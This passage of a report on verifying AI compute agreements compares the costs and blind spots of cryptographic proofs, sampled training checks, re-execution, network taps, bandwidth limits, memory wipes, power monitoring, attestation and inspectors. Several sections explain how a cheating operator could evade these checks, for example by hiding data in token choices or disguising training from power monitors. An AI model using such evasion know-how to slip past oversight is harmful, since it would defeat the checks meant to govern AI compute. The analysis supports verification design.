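
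That judgement looks reasonable for large-scale training, but not for every kind of training. An update to a trillion-parameter model takes one terabyte at eight bits per parameter, so 30 terabytes would hold only 30 uncompressed updates. But the developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained over slow connections, compressed their updates 146-fold from 32-bit numbers and exchanged them once every 30 steps. With the same compression, 30 terabytes would hold about 1,100 updates. Twenty racks could exchange 55 each, enough for about 1,650 training steps at the same frequency. That is far too few to train a large model from scratch, but it could be enough to fine-tune one.

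The reply also leaves out some of the prover's work. For a context of 10,000 tokens, the prover has to show that the step used the right 300 megabytes of keys and values. It also has to fingerprint every token's keys and values, whether or not the verifier ever picks that token, which adds to the running overhead.

Newer systems largely remove the objection by proving a whole reply at once, as Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving all 4,096 tokens of a sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At 50 times, setting aside 0.1% of compute for proofs would be enough to prove one reply in 50,000.

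However, a cheater can falsify every token in a reply, so more false tokens than false items escape detection. This also applies to FlashProve, the source of the multiple of 80, where the 80,000 items in the table would be windows of up to 1,024 tokens. Each window would contain about 360 reply tokens, so a cheater who falsified whole replies could expect to get about 29 million tokens past the verifier. That is still 35 times fewer than a billion, and the proof also covers the keys and values, so the cheater could hide data only in the tokens.

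Sampling can also leak secrets if the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Sable's aren't. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so a rival state could obtain them by requesting enough samples.

A larger sample would also not stop the prover from hiding a message in its choice of tokens, which it can do if the verifier tolerates the occasional differences between a model and its whole-number version. In the informal test, these differences left room for about 0.3 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre writing a trillion tokens a day could send about 37 gigabytes of hidden data a day, and every token would pass the check. Serving the whole-number version to everyone would close this gap too.

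### Sampling a training run

In a design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier samples steps from a training run, then checks a sample of the numbers calculated in those steps. They have estimated the cost for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, but nobody has built the whole system.

Before training starts, the developer writes a precise description of one training step, including the model's layers, the number formats and the order of additions. It publishes a single fingerprint covering this description, the training data and the starting weights. The fingerprint combines smaller fingerprints in a tree, so the developer can later show that one number belongs to the record without revealing the others. The developer can also commit to a limit on the run's total compute. The verifier commits to a secret random number.

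The verifier then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves the result. This ties the written description to what the software does.

During training, the chips fingerprint six sets of numbers in every layer at every step, about 35 gigabytes per step. Each step's fingerprint incorporates the one before it, which stops the developer from reordering or replacing steps later. The developer also stores the weights from recent steps. Each copy takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps need 81 terabytes.

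So far all of the evidence comes from the developer, who could fabricate a consistent record of calculations that never happened. The verifier therefore taps the cables between servers and takes its own fingerprints of the data passing through. A cheaper version uses programmable network cards that sign records of the traffic, but the verifier then has to trust the cards' software.

Once the developer has published the record, the verifier signs it and reveals its random number, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The developer reloads the stored weights and repeats the chosen step on its ordinary chips. For each sampled entry in a matrix multiplication, it then proves three things:

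- The inputs, weights and result match the published fingerprints.
- Multiplying the inputs and weights in the declared order, with the chip's own rounding, gives that result.
- If the chips sent the value to another server, the same value appears in the record from the tap.

The verifier sees none of these numbers, only a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

One matrix multiplication in the attention part of a layer produces about 34 million entries. Proving a random sample of 4,605 of them takes about 7,300 times less work than proving them all.

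### How much 4,605 samples can detect

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose 4,605 samples to detect an error in 1% of the entries with probability 1 − 10⁻²⁰. The probability that the sample misses every wrong entry is

(1 − 0.01)^4,605 ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹

so the figure is right, and 4,583 samples would have been enough. But the protection weakens quickly if the errors are rarer. With 0.1% of entries wrong, the same sample misses them all about 1% of the time. If only one of the 34 million entries is wrong, the chance of catching it is about one in 7,300.

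The design also uses only 500 samples for the output of attention, because chips calculate it without storing the intermediate results and each sample takes much more work to prove. If 1% of the output values were wrong, the check would miss the problem about 0.7% of the time.

These probabilities apply only within a step that the verifier has already picked. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier checks 1,000 steps, it misses all the false ones with probability 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. That is good protection, but the chance of a miss is still far higher than 10⁻²⁰.

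### Running overhead or proving?

The running overhead in this design is $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. The cost of proving depends on what the verifier asks for.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mix of checks that totals $326,000: 10,000 of single operations at $12 each, 500 of one layer at $60 each, 100 of six consecutive layers at $360 each, and ten of full steps at $14,000 each. But for general protection against a cheater who adapts to the checks, their appendix allows for 500 to 1,000 checks of full steps.

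| Cost on a $100 million run | Amount | Share of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofs to enforce a compute cap | $15,000 to $25,000 | about 0.02% |
| Proofs for the lighter mix | $326,000 | 0.33% |
| Proofs of 500 to 1,000 full steps | $7 million to $14 million | 7% to 14% |
| Running overhead | $2 million to $10 million | 2% to 10% |

With the lighter mix, the running overhead costs 6 to 31 times as much as the proofs. Proving becomes the larger cost at between about 140 and 710 full steps.

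The lighter mix works well against widespread cheating. If every operation in 1% of the steps is false, about 100 of the 10,000 single-operation checks will find a false operation. But a cheater could falsify just one of the roughly 2,600 matrix multiplications in each of those steps. The single-operation checks would then together have about a 4% chance of catching the cheating, and the ten full-step checks about 10%. It isn't clear how much anyone could gain from such a small deviation, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest deviation worth exploiting as an open problem.

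The $14,000 check also covers less than a full step of a real run, because it is priced for a step of only 2,048 tokens. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens at the usual six operations per parameter per token. Over the 100,000 steps in the suggested plan, that is about 156 million tokens per step, or about 76,000 times as many as the check covers. Training on 2,048 tokens would cost about 1.3 cents, so the check costs roughly a million times as much as the training it verifies.

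This is close to the multiple in the informal test, which also reproduced the chip's arithmetic exactly. The design is affordable because the verifier checks so little of the run. The small size of each check hardly matters for catching widespread cheating, since the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the number of items. But it does make the verifier less likely to find one particular false calculation. Checking that the developer correctly combined thousands of partial updates would presumably cost extra.

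Enforcing a compute cap is much cheaper because exceeding it leaves clearer traces:

- A larger model doesn't fit the published description, so a check of its weights or layers fails.
- Extra training steps produce extra traffic between servers, which the taps count.
- Extra data doesn't match the committed dataset. If a developer uses α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks expose it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks are enough to catch a doubling with 99% probability, and 49 will catch a 10% increase.

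For a cap on declared training, the running overhead is the main cost. The same is true of inference if the prover uses 0.1% of its compute for proofs and accepts a slowdown of a few per cent for reproducible execution. This could change if reproducible execution added almost no cost. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes an emulator that copies a chip's arithmetic exactly, including the order in which it adds blocks of numbers, so the chip can keep its fast software. The paper covers only inference, but if something similar worked for training, the running overhead would be mainly fingerprinting, at $0.5 million to $1.5 million, which is about the cost of proving 40 to 110 full steps.

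### How uncertain the estimates are

To estimate proving costs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that each chip can handle about a million of the proof's equations per second, which they say may be optimistic. They also assume about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

A bigger uncertainty is backpropagation, the backward pass of each training step. Nobody has proved the backward pass for a complete language model in the number formats that developers use. The design's next milestone is a model with only one million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

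Existing results are for easier cases. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. They consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

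Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted. This could verify a claim about what a model can do, but not how much compute was used to train it.

The running overhead is uncertain too. In tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, reproducible execution added 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192, so longer sequences could well exceed the range. Splitting single layers between chips might add another 6% to 10% with the less damaging of the two reproducible settings, which would bring the worst case to about 20%. The researchers expect the real effect to be small because chips can calculate while they exchange data, but the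 researchers haven't tested this on a full run.

The proofs also depend on a zkVM, a general-purpose program that proves another program ran correctly. In *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, the investment firm a16z crypto divided the mathematical verification of zkVMs into three stages and expected no zkVM to complete the first for at least two years. If an error in the zkVM lets a false proof pass, checking a larger sample doesn't help, because the cheater can exploit the same error every time.

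Honest developers could also fail checks, because chips occasionally make errors without any warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. A verifier would rarely sample one, but it couldn't treat a single failed check as proof of cheating, and a cheater could try to pass off a falsified result as a hardware fault.

They estimate that a working proof of concept is about three years away, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Even then, the basic design wouldn't cover reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres, both of which are common at the frontier.

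### Rare violations and undeclared work

Sampling is weakest against a single decisive violation. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model and swaps its weights into a declared run between two steps. Only one transition in the record is false. If the run has 100,000 steps and the verifier checks 1,000 of them, it has a 1% chance of checking the false one. A penalty would then have to be about a hundred times the gain to deter the developer.

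Lim and Yong ran into the same problem when they built a sampled proof for Llama-2-70B. They divided one pass through the model into 163 chunks and always proved the two that involve the prompt and the answer, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. The five proofs took 21 minutes. A single false chunk among the 161 had a 1.9% chance of being sampled, and raising that to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. Proving time also falls more slowly than coverage. With the smaller TinyLlama, proving 15% of the chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

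A verifier that must find one altered item has to check nearly everything. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model divided into 27 million blocks. If someone has tampered with a single block, the verifier must check 95% of the blocks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so it is simpler to check the whole model.

The verifier can also choose some items deliberately. *ReplayAudit* has an extension that commits the provider to the model's reported error and the size of the weight change at each step. A verifier could check every step where these figures jump and sample the rest at random. Swapping in another model's weights would probably cause such a jump, unless the provider falsified the reported figures too.

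Keeping records long enough is another difficulty. The 81 terabytes of stored weights cover only the last 100 steps, and keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take a thousand times as much space. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recalculate the steps between them. Otherwise, the verifier has to issue its challenges throughout the run, before the developer deletes the weights.

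Sampling, like every other test of declared work, can't show that all the work was declared. Network taps can expose undeclared training that sends data between servers in a monitored data centre, but they don't capture traffic between chips inside one server or anything in a building the verifier doesn't know about. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps for evidence, whether the verifier then re-runs the sampled work in an isolated facility (the paper's preferred option) or asks for zero-knowledge proofs.

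## What do the cheaper methods cost, and what do they leave unproved?

Without a cryptographic proof, a verifier can read the operator's records, rerun some of the work, or measure what goes into and out of a data centre. These methods need far less computation than proofs, but they require more trust, and most cover only part of what the chips did.

### Compute records checked by auditors

The simplest evidence is a developer's own account of how it uses its chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between purposes and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work.

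For every job, a company would log the chip-hours used, the type of chip, who started the job, and the model, code or data involved. It would convert hours on different chips to a common unit and estimate how much capacity sat idle. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%.

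The company would also publish descriptions of about 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in this class were mislabelled, and an auditor could recognise any mislabelled project from its description, the auditor would have a 96% chance of finding at least one among 30 projects. If only 1% were mislabelled, the chance would drop to 26%.

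Dean and Larsen think that the basic version would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail, so the 6% is best read as a judgement.

If the 6% error is a share of a company's total compute, the records could support a broad slowdown but not a cap on single training runs. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of compute. A company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, which is still far below the 66% in their example of a company that isn't slowing down. But at Anthropic's late-2026 spending rate of about $40 billion a year, 6% is $2.4 billion, nearly five times the cost of training Grok 4.

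The method needs auditors rather than chips. If 50 auditors cost $300,000 each a year (an assumed figure), the total would be $15 million, or less than 0.04% of $40 billion. The auditors would see code, datasets, project descriptions and customer transcripts, except those of customers who had arranged for the company to keep none. A company might show these to an auditor from its own country, but a state is unlikely to let a rival's auditors see them.

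Lifland separates two tasks for the auditors: confirming that the compute they can see is allocated as reported, and confirming that there is no other compute. Logs help mainly with the first. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about work done on outside compute and about capabilities research labeled as something else. Both can happen without anyone explicitly setting out to deceive.

### Running a sample of the work again

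A verifier that distrusts the logs can re-execute some of the work. Public discussion of Plan A included an example of what this might cost. Suppose that a replay server has 1% of a data centre's compute and that each computation costs ten times as much to repeat as it did originally, because the server has to run software written for different chips. The share it can check is

1% ÷ 10 = 0.1%

or one computation in a thousand. By the sampling formula, an operator could expect to get about 1,000 false computations past the verifier before one was caught. For the one-gigawatt data centre in the earlier example, a server of this size would cost about $380 million to build, or $81 million a year including electricity.

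Whether 1,000 false computations matter depends on how large each one can be. If each is a 10,000-token reply from a model like Llama 4 Maverick, they total about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval for training. If each could be an hour's work on a rack of 72 chips, running at the speed Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 15 times that threshold. An agreement that relies on replay therefore has to limit the size of each computation as well as set the number of checks.

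#### Who owns the replay server?

A verifier that supplies the server can see exactly which program and weights the server runs. Checking them is easy if the agreement has a list of approved models and code. Without a list, the verifier has to decide whether unfamiliar code trains a model, and the operator may have disguised it. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no program can make this judgement correctly for all code.

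The drawback is that the verifier's server then holds the prover's secrets. Engineers may be able to limit hidden transmissions from the server to about a kilobit per second. At that speed, a trillion-parameter model's weights would take two and a half years to leak, even if compressed a hundredfold, but short technical secrets and users' private messages would still be at risk.

If the prover supplies the server instead, its secrets stay on its own hardware. The verifier sees only cryptographic fingerprints and checks that the declared inputs lead to the declared outputs. It can't read the code, so it has to rule out training another way.

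One proposal would limit the data entering and leaving each computation, and the compute used in between. One of its authors explained why this might work. Reproducing a reply from an approved model takes only about 2 megabytes of input, even for a million tokens. Reproducing a training step of a very large model also takes the weights and other stored values from the previous step, which total 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times as much. Someone training a model might still find ways to shrink the steps, and that author had not yet worked out whether the proposal held up.

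*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a setup in which neither side has to trust the other's server. Each side brings its own equipment into an isolated facility in the prover's building. The verifier's part is a simple controller, which sends the inputs to a fast chip but withholds the result the prover claimed. A rigged chip can't copy an answer it hasn't received, so the verifier can use ordinary AI chips without trusting them. The two sides' equipment must reach the same verdict, and the prover uses a split optical fibre to monitor everything that leaves.

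This arrangement needs more equipment and engineering time, and it still leaks a little information. Each failed check can reveal one bit to the verifier, so the two sides have to agree in advance how many failures to allow before they investigate. The design is also a working draft published to invite criticism.

### Network taps and bandwidth limits

Re-execution shows that a declared computation gives the declared result. A network tap provides evidence that the result is the one that left the chips. It sends the verifier only fingerprints of the traffic. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes taps with fixed functions and no changeable software, which would be harder to attack. The prover would recompute the fingerprints to check that the taps sent nothing else.

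Its author expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on the whole retrofit costing less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Those figures are targets rather than prices. A related problem is that taps are useful only if nearly all communication passes through them, and an operator might try to send data out by another physical route. Most of the published cost evidence concerns this problem.

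*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the parts needed to close off such routes would cost less than 1% of the monitored cluster's cost. The estimate is based on a three-week survey. For the one-gigawatt data centre, the parts would cost less than the replay server. Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections would cost extra.

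The estimate is low partly because the defences would let a few kilobits of data per second leak out. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters out of the building would take over three years. That rate is slow enough to prevent most hidden training between sites, but not the theft of a short technical secret.

Taps are much cheaper for inference than for training. According to MIRI, a group of racks can serve customers with a connection of only a few gigabits per second, even when each chip handles thousands of tokens per second. During training, groups of racks exchange far more data, so the verifier has to either tap very fast links or draw its boundary around the whole cluster, in which case it can't see the traffic inside.

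A verifier could also limit how much data each rack can send, whatever the data contains. Plan A would remove the fast network that racks use to exchange data during training. An informal analysis suggests limiting the remaining connection to 10 megabytes per second per rack, because a typical rack running a language model needs only a few. At the 10-megabyte limit, sending a full update to a trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter would take 28 hours.

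Developers could respond by compressing updates and sending them less often. With the methods used for Covenant-72B, each update would shrink to about 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send, and the racks would exchange one after every 30 training steps. If a step takes ten seconds, the racks would compute for five minutes and then wait for 46, so training would be about ten times slower. That is far short of the analysis's target of a thousandfold slowdown. The estimate is rough, because Covenant-72B was trained on 20 groups of chips and a frontier data centre would have thousands.

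Bandwidth limits expose no secrets and cost little for a service that handles text. They are harder to apply to video, because a service that generates video sends out much more data and an AI agent that watches a screen takes in much more. The agreement would have to restrict these services or loosen the limit for them.

### Wiping memory

An undeclared training run has to store its progress somewhere. If the operator regularly erases a rack's memory and reloads only approved models, the run loses any progress not stored elsewhere.

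Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how an engineering company tested a way to prove the erasure. The verifier sends a starting value, and the operator's machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a time limit too short for the machine to recalculate them. If the answers are correct and on time, the machine must have been storing the numbers, so its memory had almost no room for anything else.

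The numbers have to be slow to recalculate, which also makes them slow to produce. Filling 130 gibibytes would have taken 61 hours, because the machine would have had to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it kept. Amodo Design shortened the process by dividing the memory into smaller blocks. Scaling up from measurements on Nvidia H200 chips, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks.

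With the disks, the estimate is about 24 hours. The company tried to fill a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, but the drive averaged only about 160 mebibytes per second and took an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 system has about 15 times as much storage. The 24-hour figure therefore depends heavily on one slow drive, and filling several drives in parallel might be much faster. A whole rack would take about as long as one tray if all its trays worked at once, which would be necessary to stop the operator moving data between them.

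It is also unclear how much storage would remain unwiped. The same informal analysis used Amodo Design's figures to calculate that about 110 terabytes per rack would survive a full wipe, largely in spare capacity that drives hide from the computers they serve. Amodo Design estimates that filling a rack takes 500 terabytes of data. The company expects less than one gibibyte to be unwipeable once it has a minimal operating system, but that figure apparently excludes the hidden capacity.

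A contributor to Plan A proposes solving both problems by keeping disks outside the racks. A 43-minute wipe once a day would then take up 3% of a rack's working time, plus the time to reload the model. If the disks stay in the racks and each wipe takes 24 hours, even a weekly wipe would take up a seventh of the working time.

Wiping reveals nothing about the operator's models or customers. The verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's chips either, but it has to know how much memory the machines contain and be sure they can't fetch the answers from somewhere else.

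### Measuring power

Training and inference draw power in different patterns, so power readings can help tell them apart. Chips can report their own power use at almost no cost, but the operator controls the software that reads those reports and could substitute old readings. Two recent studies instead measured the current with a clip-on probe around the power cables, and an auditor could own the probe.

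For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of a single H200 chip running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software learned from labelled examples, then told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy in recordings of models it had not seen before.

They also tested four ways of disguising training, trying the software on each one after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so even an operator who evaded detection would train more slowly.

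In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current and fitted a model only to permitted work (inference and idling), so he needed no examples of prohibited work. The model raised an alarm when anything looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, continuous monitoring caught all 188 episodes, half of them within three seconds.

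The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish the true rate, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine signals from many chips or to check alarms automatically.

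The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. Kimpson found that leaving out idle time caused an obvious failure, because the monitor then raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A corrupted recording was more dangerous, because if the operator ran training while the verifier recorded supposedly permitted work, the monitor could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong. A determined operator can also make prohibited work imitate the signals of permitted work, so a normal reading doesn't prove compliance.

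The main expense is probably access. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the auditor would need physical access to the hardware and would probably have to monitor it on site all the time. The recorders could be simple, because accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one measurement in 256. The auditor does not see the operator's models, but other researchers have used electrical and magnetic signals to recover parts of a model's design, so the operator would want to control where the recordings go.

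### Hardware attestation

Some recent chips already offer hardware attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending it to a whole data centre. The system would link signed statements from each component to tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered the building, and outside auditors could check them all.

The running cost comes from a slowdown. The chip usually has to work in a protected mode that encrypts the data it exchanges with the rest of the server, with the largest effect on work that moves a lot of data. Each 1% of slowdown would cost $4.9 million on a training run the size of Grok 4's.

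Trust is the greater difficulty for rival states. If an American company makes the chips, China may worry that the company will give an American operator the secret keys needed to sign false statements. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that researchers have built malicious circuits that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. It adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

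One answer is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that issues the statements, and to build that processor from a public design in an inspected factory. The informal analysis of Plan A found little progress on this idea since it was first published. The expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board differ so widely that a budget for this approach would be mostly guesswork.

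### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Several of these methods depend on having inspectors on site, who can confirm that nobody has bypassed a tap, added an undeclared disk or moved a probe. In the inspections MIRI describes, an inspector can look over the outside of most racks quickly, but opening a server takes it out of service, and taking a component apart may destroy it. If 1% of servers contain an undeclared device and inspectors recognise it whenever they see it, opening 300 servers at random will expose at least one with 95% probability. But inspectors may not recognise every device, and MIRI isn't sure that even a destructive search would find the best-hidden ones.

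In the 1990s, the IAEA's safeguards budget came to about $7,400 per day of inspection, or perhaps $15,000 at today's prices. At that rate, ten inspectors working every day of the year would cost roughly $54 million, or 0.7% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. The host would also have to pay to protect its secrets, and that expense was considerable under the missile treaties.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human-led audits among four forms of verification and notes that they require some access and trust. Another is whistleblower protection, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employer's claims. This uses no compute and can reveal a project in a building the verifier didn't know about.

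Nobody knows how likely whistleblowers are to report a secret project. Suppose a project employs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is then 87%. If the state punishes informants so severely that each person's chance falls to 0.01%, the chance of at least one report falls to 2%. A state with a free press would therefore have reason to worry that whistleblowers would expose more of its own violations than of its rival's.

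### Which methods can find undeclared work?

Because re-execution and proofs test only declared work, inference-only verification also needs measures for undeclared computation, as Lui notes.

Within a known building, power probes can reveal undeclared work directly, while bandwidth limits and memory wipes make such work less useful. Taps can reveal traffic that no declared computation explains. Another approach is to account for nearly all of the chips' capacity, leaving little for undeclared work. That is difficult during inference, because chips generating replies spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and often use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. The operator would have to fill the unused capacity with useless calculations. According to the informal analysis, this probably could not account for 99% of capacity without slowing inference more than tenfold.

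*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three thresholds and argues that verification would have to meet at least one of them to slow training substantially:

- The operator accounts for more than 95% of computation.
- It wipes memory every few minutes.
- The verifier recomputes outputs well enough to reduce hidden communication below 0.01% of the channel's capacity.

It said that no known prototype met any of them. Amodo Design's 43 minutes is still too long for the second. Exact re-execution might meet the third, but whole-number proofs of inference would not, because rounding differences leave about 10% of ordinary text's capacity available for hidden messages.

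None of this equipment can find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats that problem as out of scope and expects the solutions to be more political than technical. The verifier would have to rely on chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

| Method | Approximate cost | Claim it supports | What the verifier must trust | Secrets at risk | Help with undeclared work |
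| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audited compute records | Under 0.1% of compute spending, with assumed staffing | Compute was divided between purposes as reported | Auditors and the company's logs | Code, data and projects, to the auditor | Little, unless auditors can also count the chips |
| Re-execution on the verifier's server | 1% of the data centre to check one computation in 1,000 | Declared code gave the declared result | Its own server | Weights, methods and users' messages | None alone |
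| Re-execution on the prover's server | Similar | Declared inputs gave the declared result within set limits | The device that makes the fingerprints | Very few | None alone |
| Network taps | Under 1% of the cluster for sealing parts, plus taps and guards | Records match the traffic | Taps and physical security | Few, if only fingerprints leave | Exposes unexplained traffic at tapped links |
| Bandwidth limits | Low for text, high for video | Racks can't exchange large updates quickly | The physical limit on each link | None | Slows it, perhaps tenfold |
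| Memory wiping | 3% of working time for a daily wipe without disks | Almost nothing else remained in memory | The memory inventory and response times | None | Erases progress stored in the rack |
| Power measurement | Probes and on-site staff | Power use looks like permitted work | Probes and the first recording | Possibly details of the model | Detects it on monitored chips |
| Hardware attestation | A slowdown that varies with the work, plus uncertain development costs | The chip ran the stated code | The chip and its maker | Few, if the chip is secure | Only on chips that take part |
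| Inspectors | About 0.7% of yearly data centre cost for ten | Equipment is as declared | The inspectors' skill and access | Whatever inspectors can see | Finds hidden equipment, and sites they can search |
| Whistleblowers | Almost no compute | Staff confirm or contradict the declaration | The informant | Whatever the informant reveals | Can expose unknown sites |

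## Should expensive proofs be kept for narrow claims?

Re-execution is cheap by comparison with a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the weights but costs about 80 to perhaps 500,000 times as much as the computation. The difference in price suggests an argument for using proofs only where nothing cheaper will do:

1. Proving all of a frontier developer's computation would exceed any plausible verification budget.
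2. A few claims take little computation to check, would settle something important, and involve secrets that rule out other methods.
3. Cheaper methods are good enough for everything else.
4. An agreement should therefore keep proofs for those few claims.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* comes close to recommending that expensive proofs be kept for narrow claims. It recommends that the parties define a narrow set of checkable claims and withhold weights, customer data and evaluation sets. But it would keep the claims narrow for every method, not just expensive proofs, and it would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and audits as well as technical tools.

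Shih and colleagues, in their paper for the Safe AI Forum, also start by turning governance goals into concrete claims. They then discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Auditors and whistleblowers would fit under oversight, and network taps and power probes under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. Their view is compatible with keeping proofs for a few claims but doesn't require it.

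### Would proving everything always cost too much?

Premise 1 holds today by a wide margin. Under a 5% ceiling, a developer could prove everything only if proving cost at most 0.05 times as much as the run itself. FlashProve's multiple is 80, which is 1,600 times too high. Even a multiple of 1 would double the cost of the run.

The multiple could fall below 1 for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic, meaning that proving the result would take less work than computing it. To multiply a 512-by-4,096 table of numbers by a 4,096-by-4,096 one, a chip does about 8.6 billion multiplications. Liang and colleagues use sumcheck, a technique in which the prover first combines the rows of one table and the columns of the other using random weights. Most of the prover's work then grows with the 19 million entries in the two tables rather than with the 8.6 billion multiplications.

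Each entry needs slow arithmetic on numbers about 255 bits long, though, and other parts of a model don't shrink in the same way. In their tests, softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, took 56% to 64% of the proving time, while multiplying by the model's weights took only about a tenth. The technique also depends on exact whole-number arithmetic, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list an equivalent for the arithmetic chips ordinarily use as an open problem. Premise 1 therefore looks safe for an agreement drafted now, but less safe for inference in ten years.

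### Claims that are small enough to prove

Suppose an agreement lets a developer release a model only after an outside evaluator has tested it. As Pogorelec points out, the evaluator cannot confirm that the public gets the same model. The developer could commit to the weights before the test and later prove that particular replies came from them. If the developer answered 1% of requests with a different model, 298 proofs of randomly chosen replies would expose the switch with 95% probability. At FlashProve's half a cent per proof, that costs about $1.50. Detecting a switch in one request in 10,000 with the same probability would take about 30,000 proofs, or $150. Proofs for a larger model or longer requests would cost more, but the total would still be small even if it grew a thousandfold.

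These proofs cover only replies that the developer serves and records. A developer might use a forbidden model only inside the company, where nobody would ask for a proof. The claim would be more useful under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would halt dangerous advances but keep current AI applications available. Inspectors would need to know that the chips left running were serving permitted models, and they could check replies against a list of commitments to those models.

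A developer could also prove a property of a finished model, such as its score on a test, at a cost that doesn't depend on the length of training. In zkLLMPoT, a system Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, the auditor first chooses the measure and the acceptable range. The developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer runs the model on the texts and proves the score.

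The standard measure is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next. An auditor could also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or score how a model handles requests it should refuse.

Proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Checking takes less than half a second. These timings leave out a lot:

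- They aren't timings of complete proofs. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, on artificial data of the right dimensions, and added up the results. They interpolated some of the costs from measurements at other sizes.
- Each timing covers one text of 512 tokens and a copy of the model rounded to whole numbers.
- Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model. The developer can reuse that commitment in later audits.
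- The chip had no other work to do. When other users shared it, the same task sometimes took up to 70 times as long.

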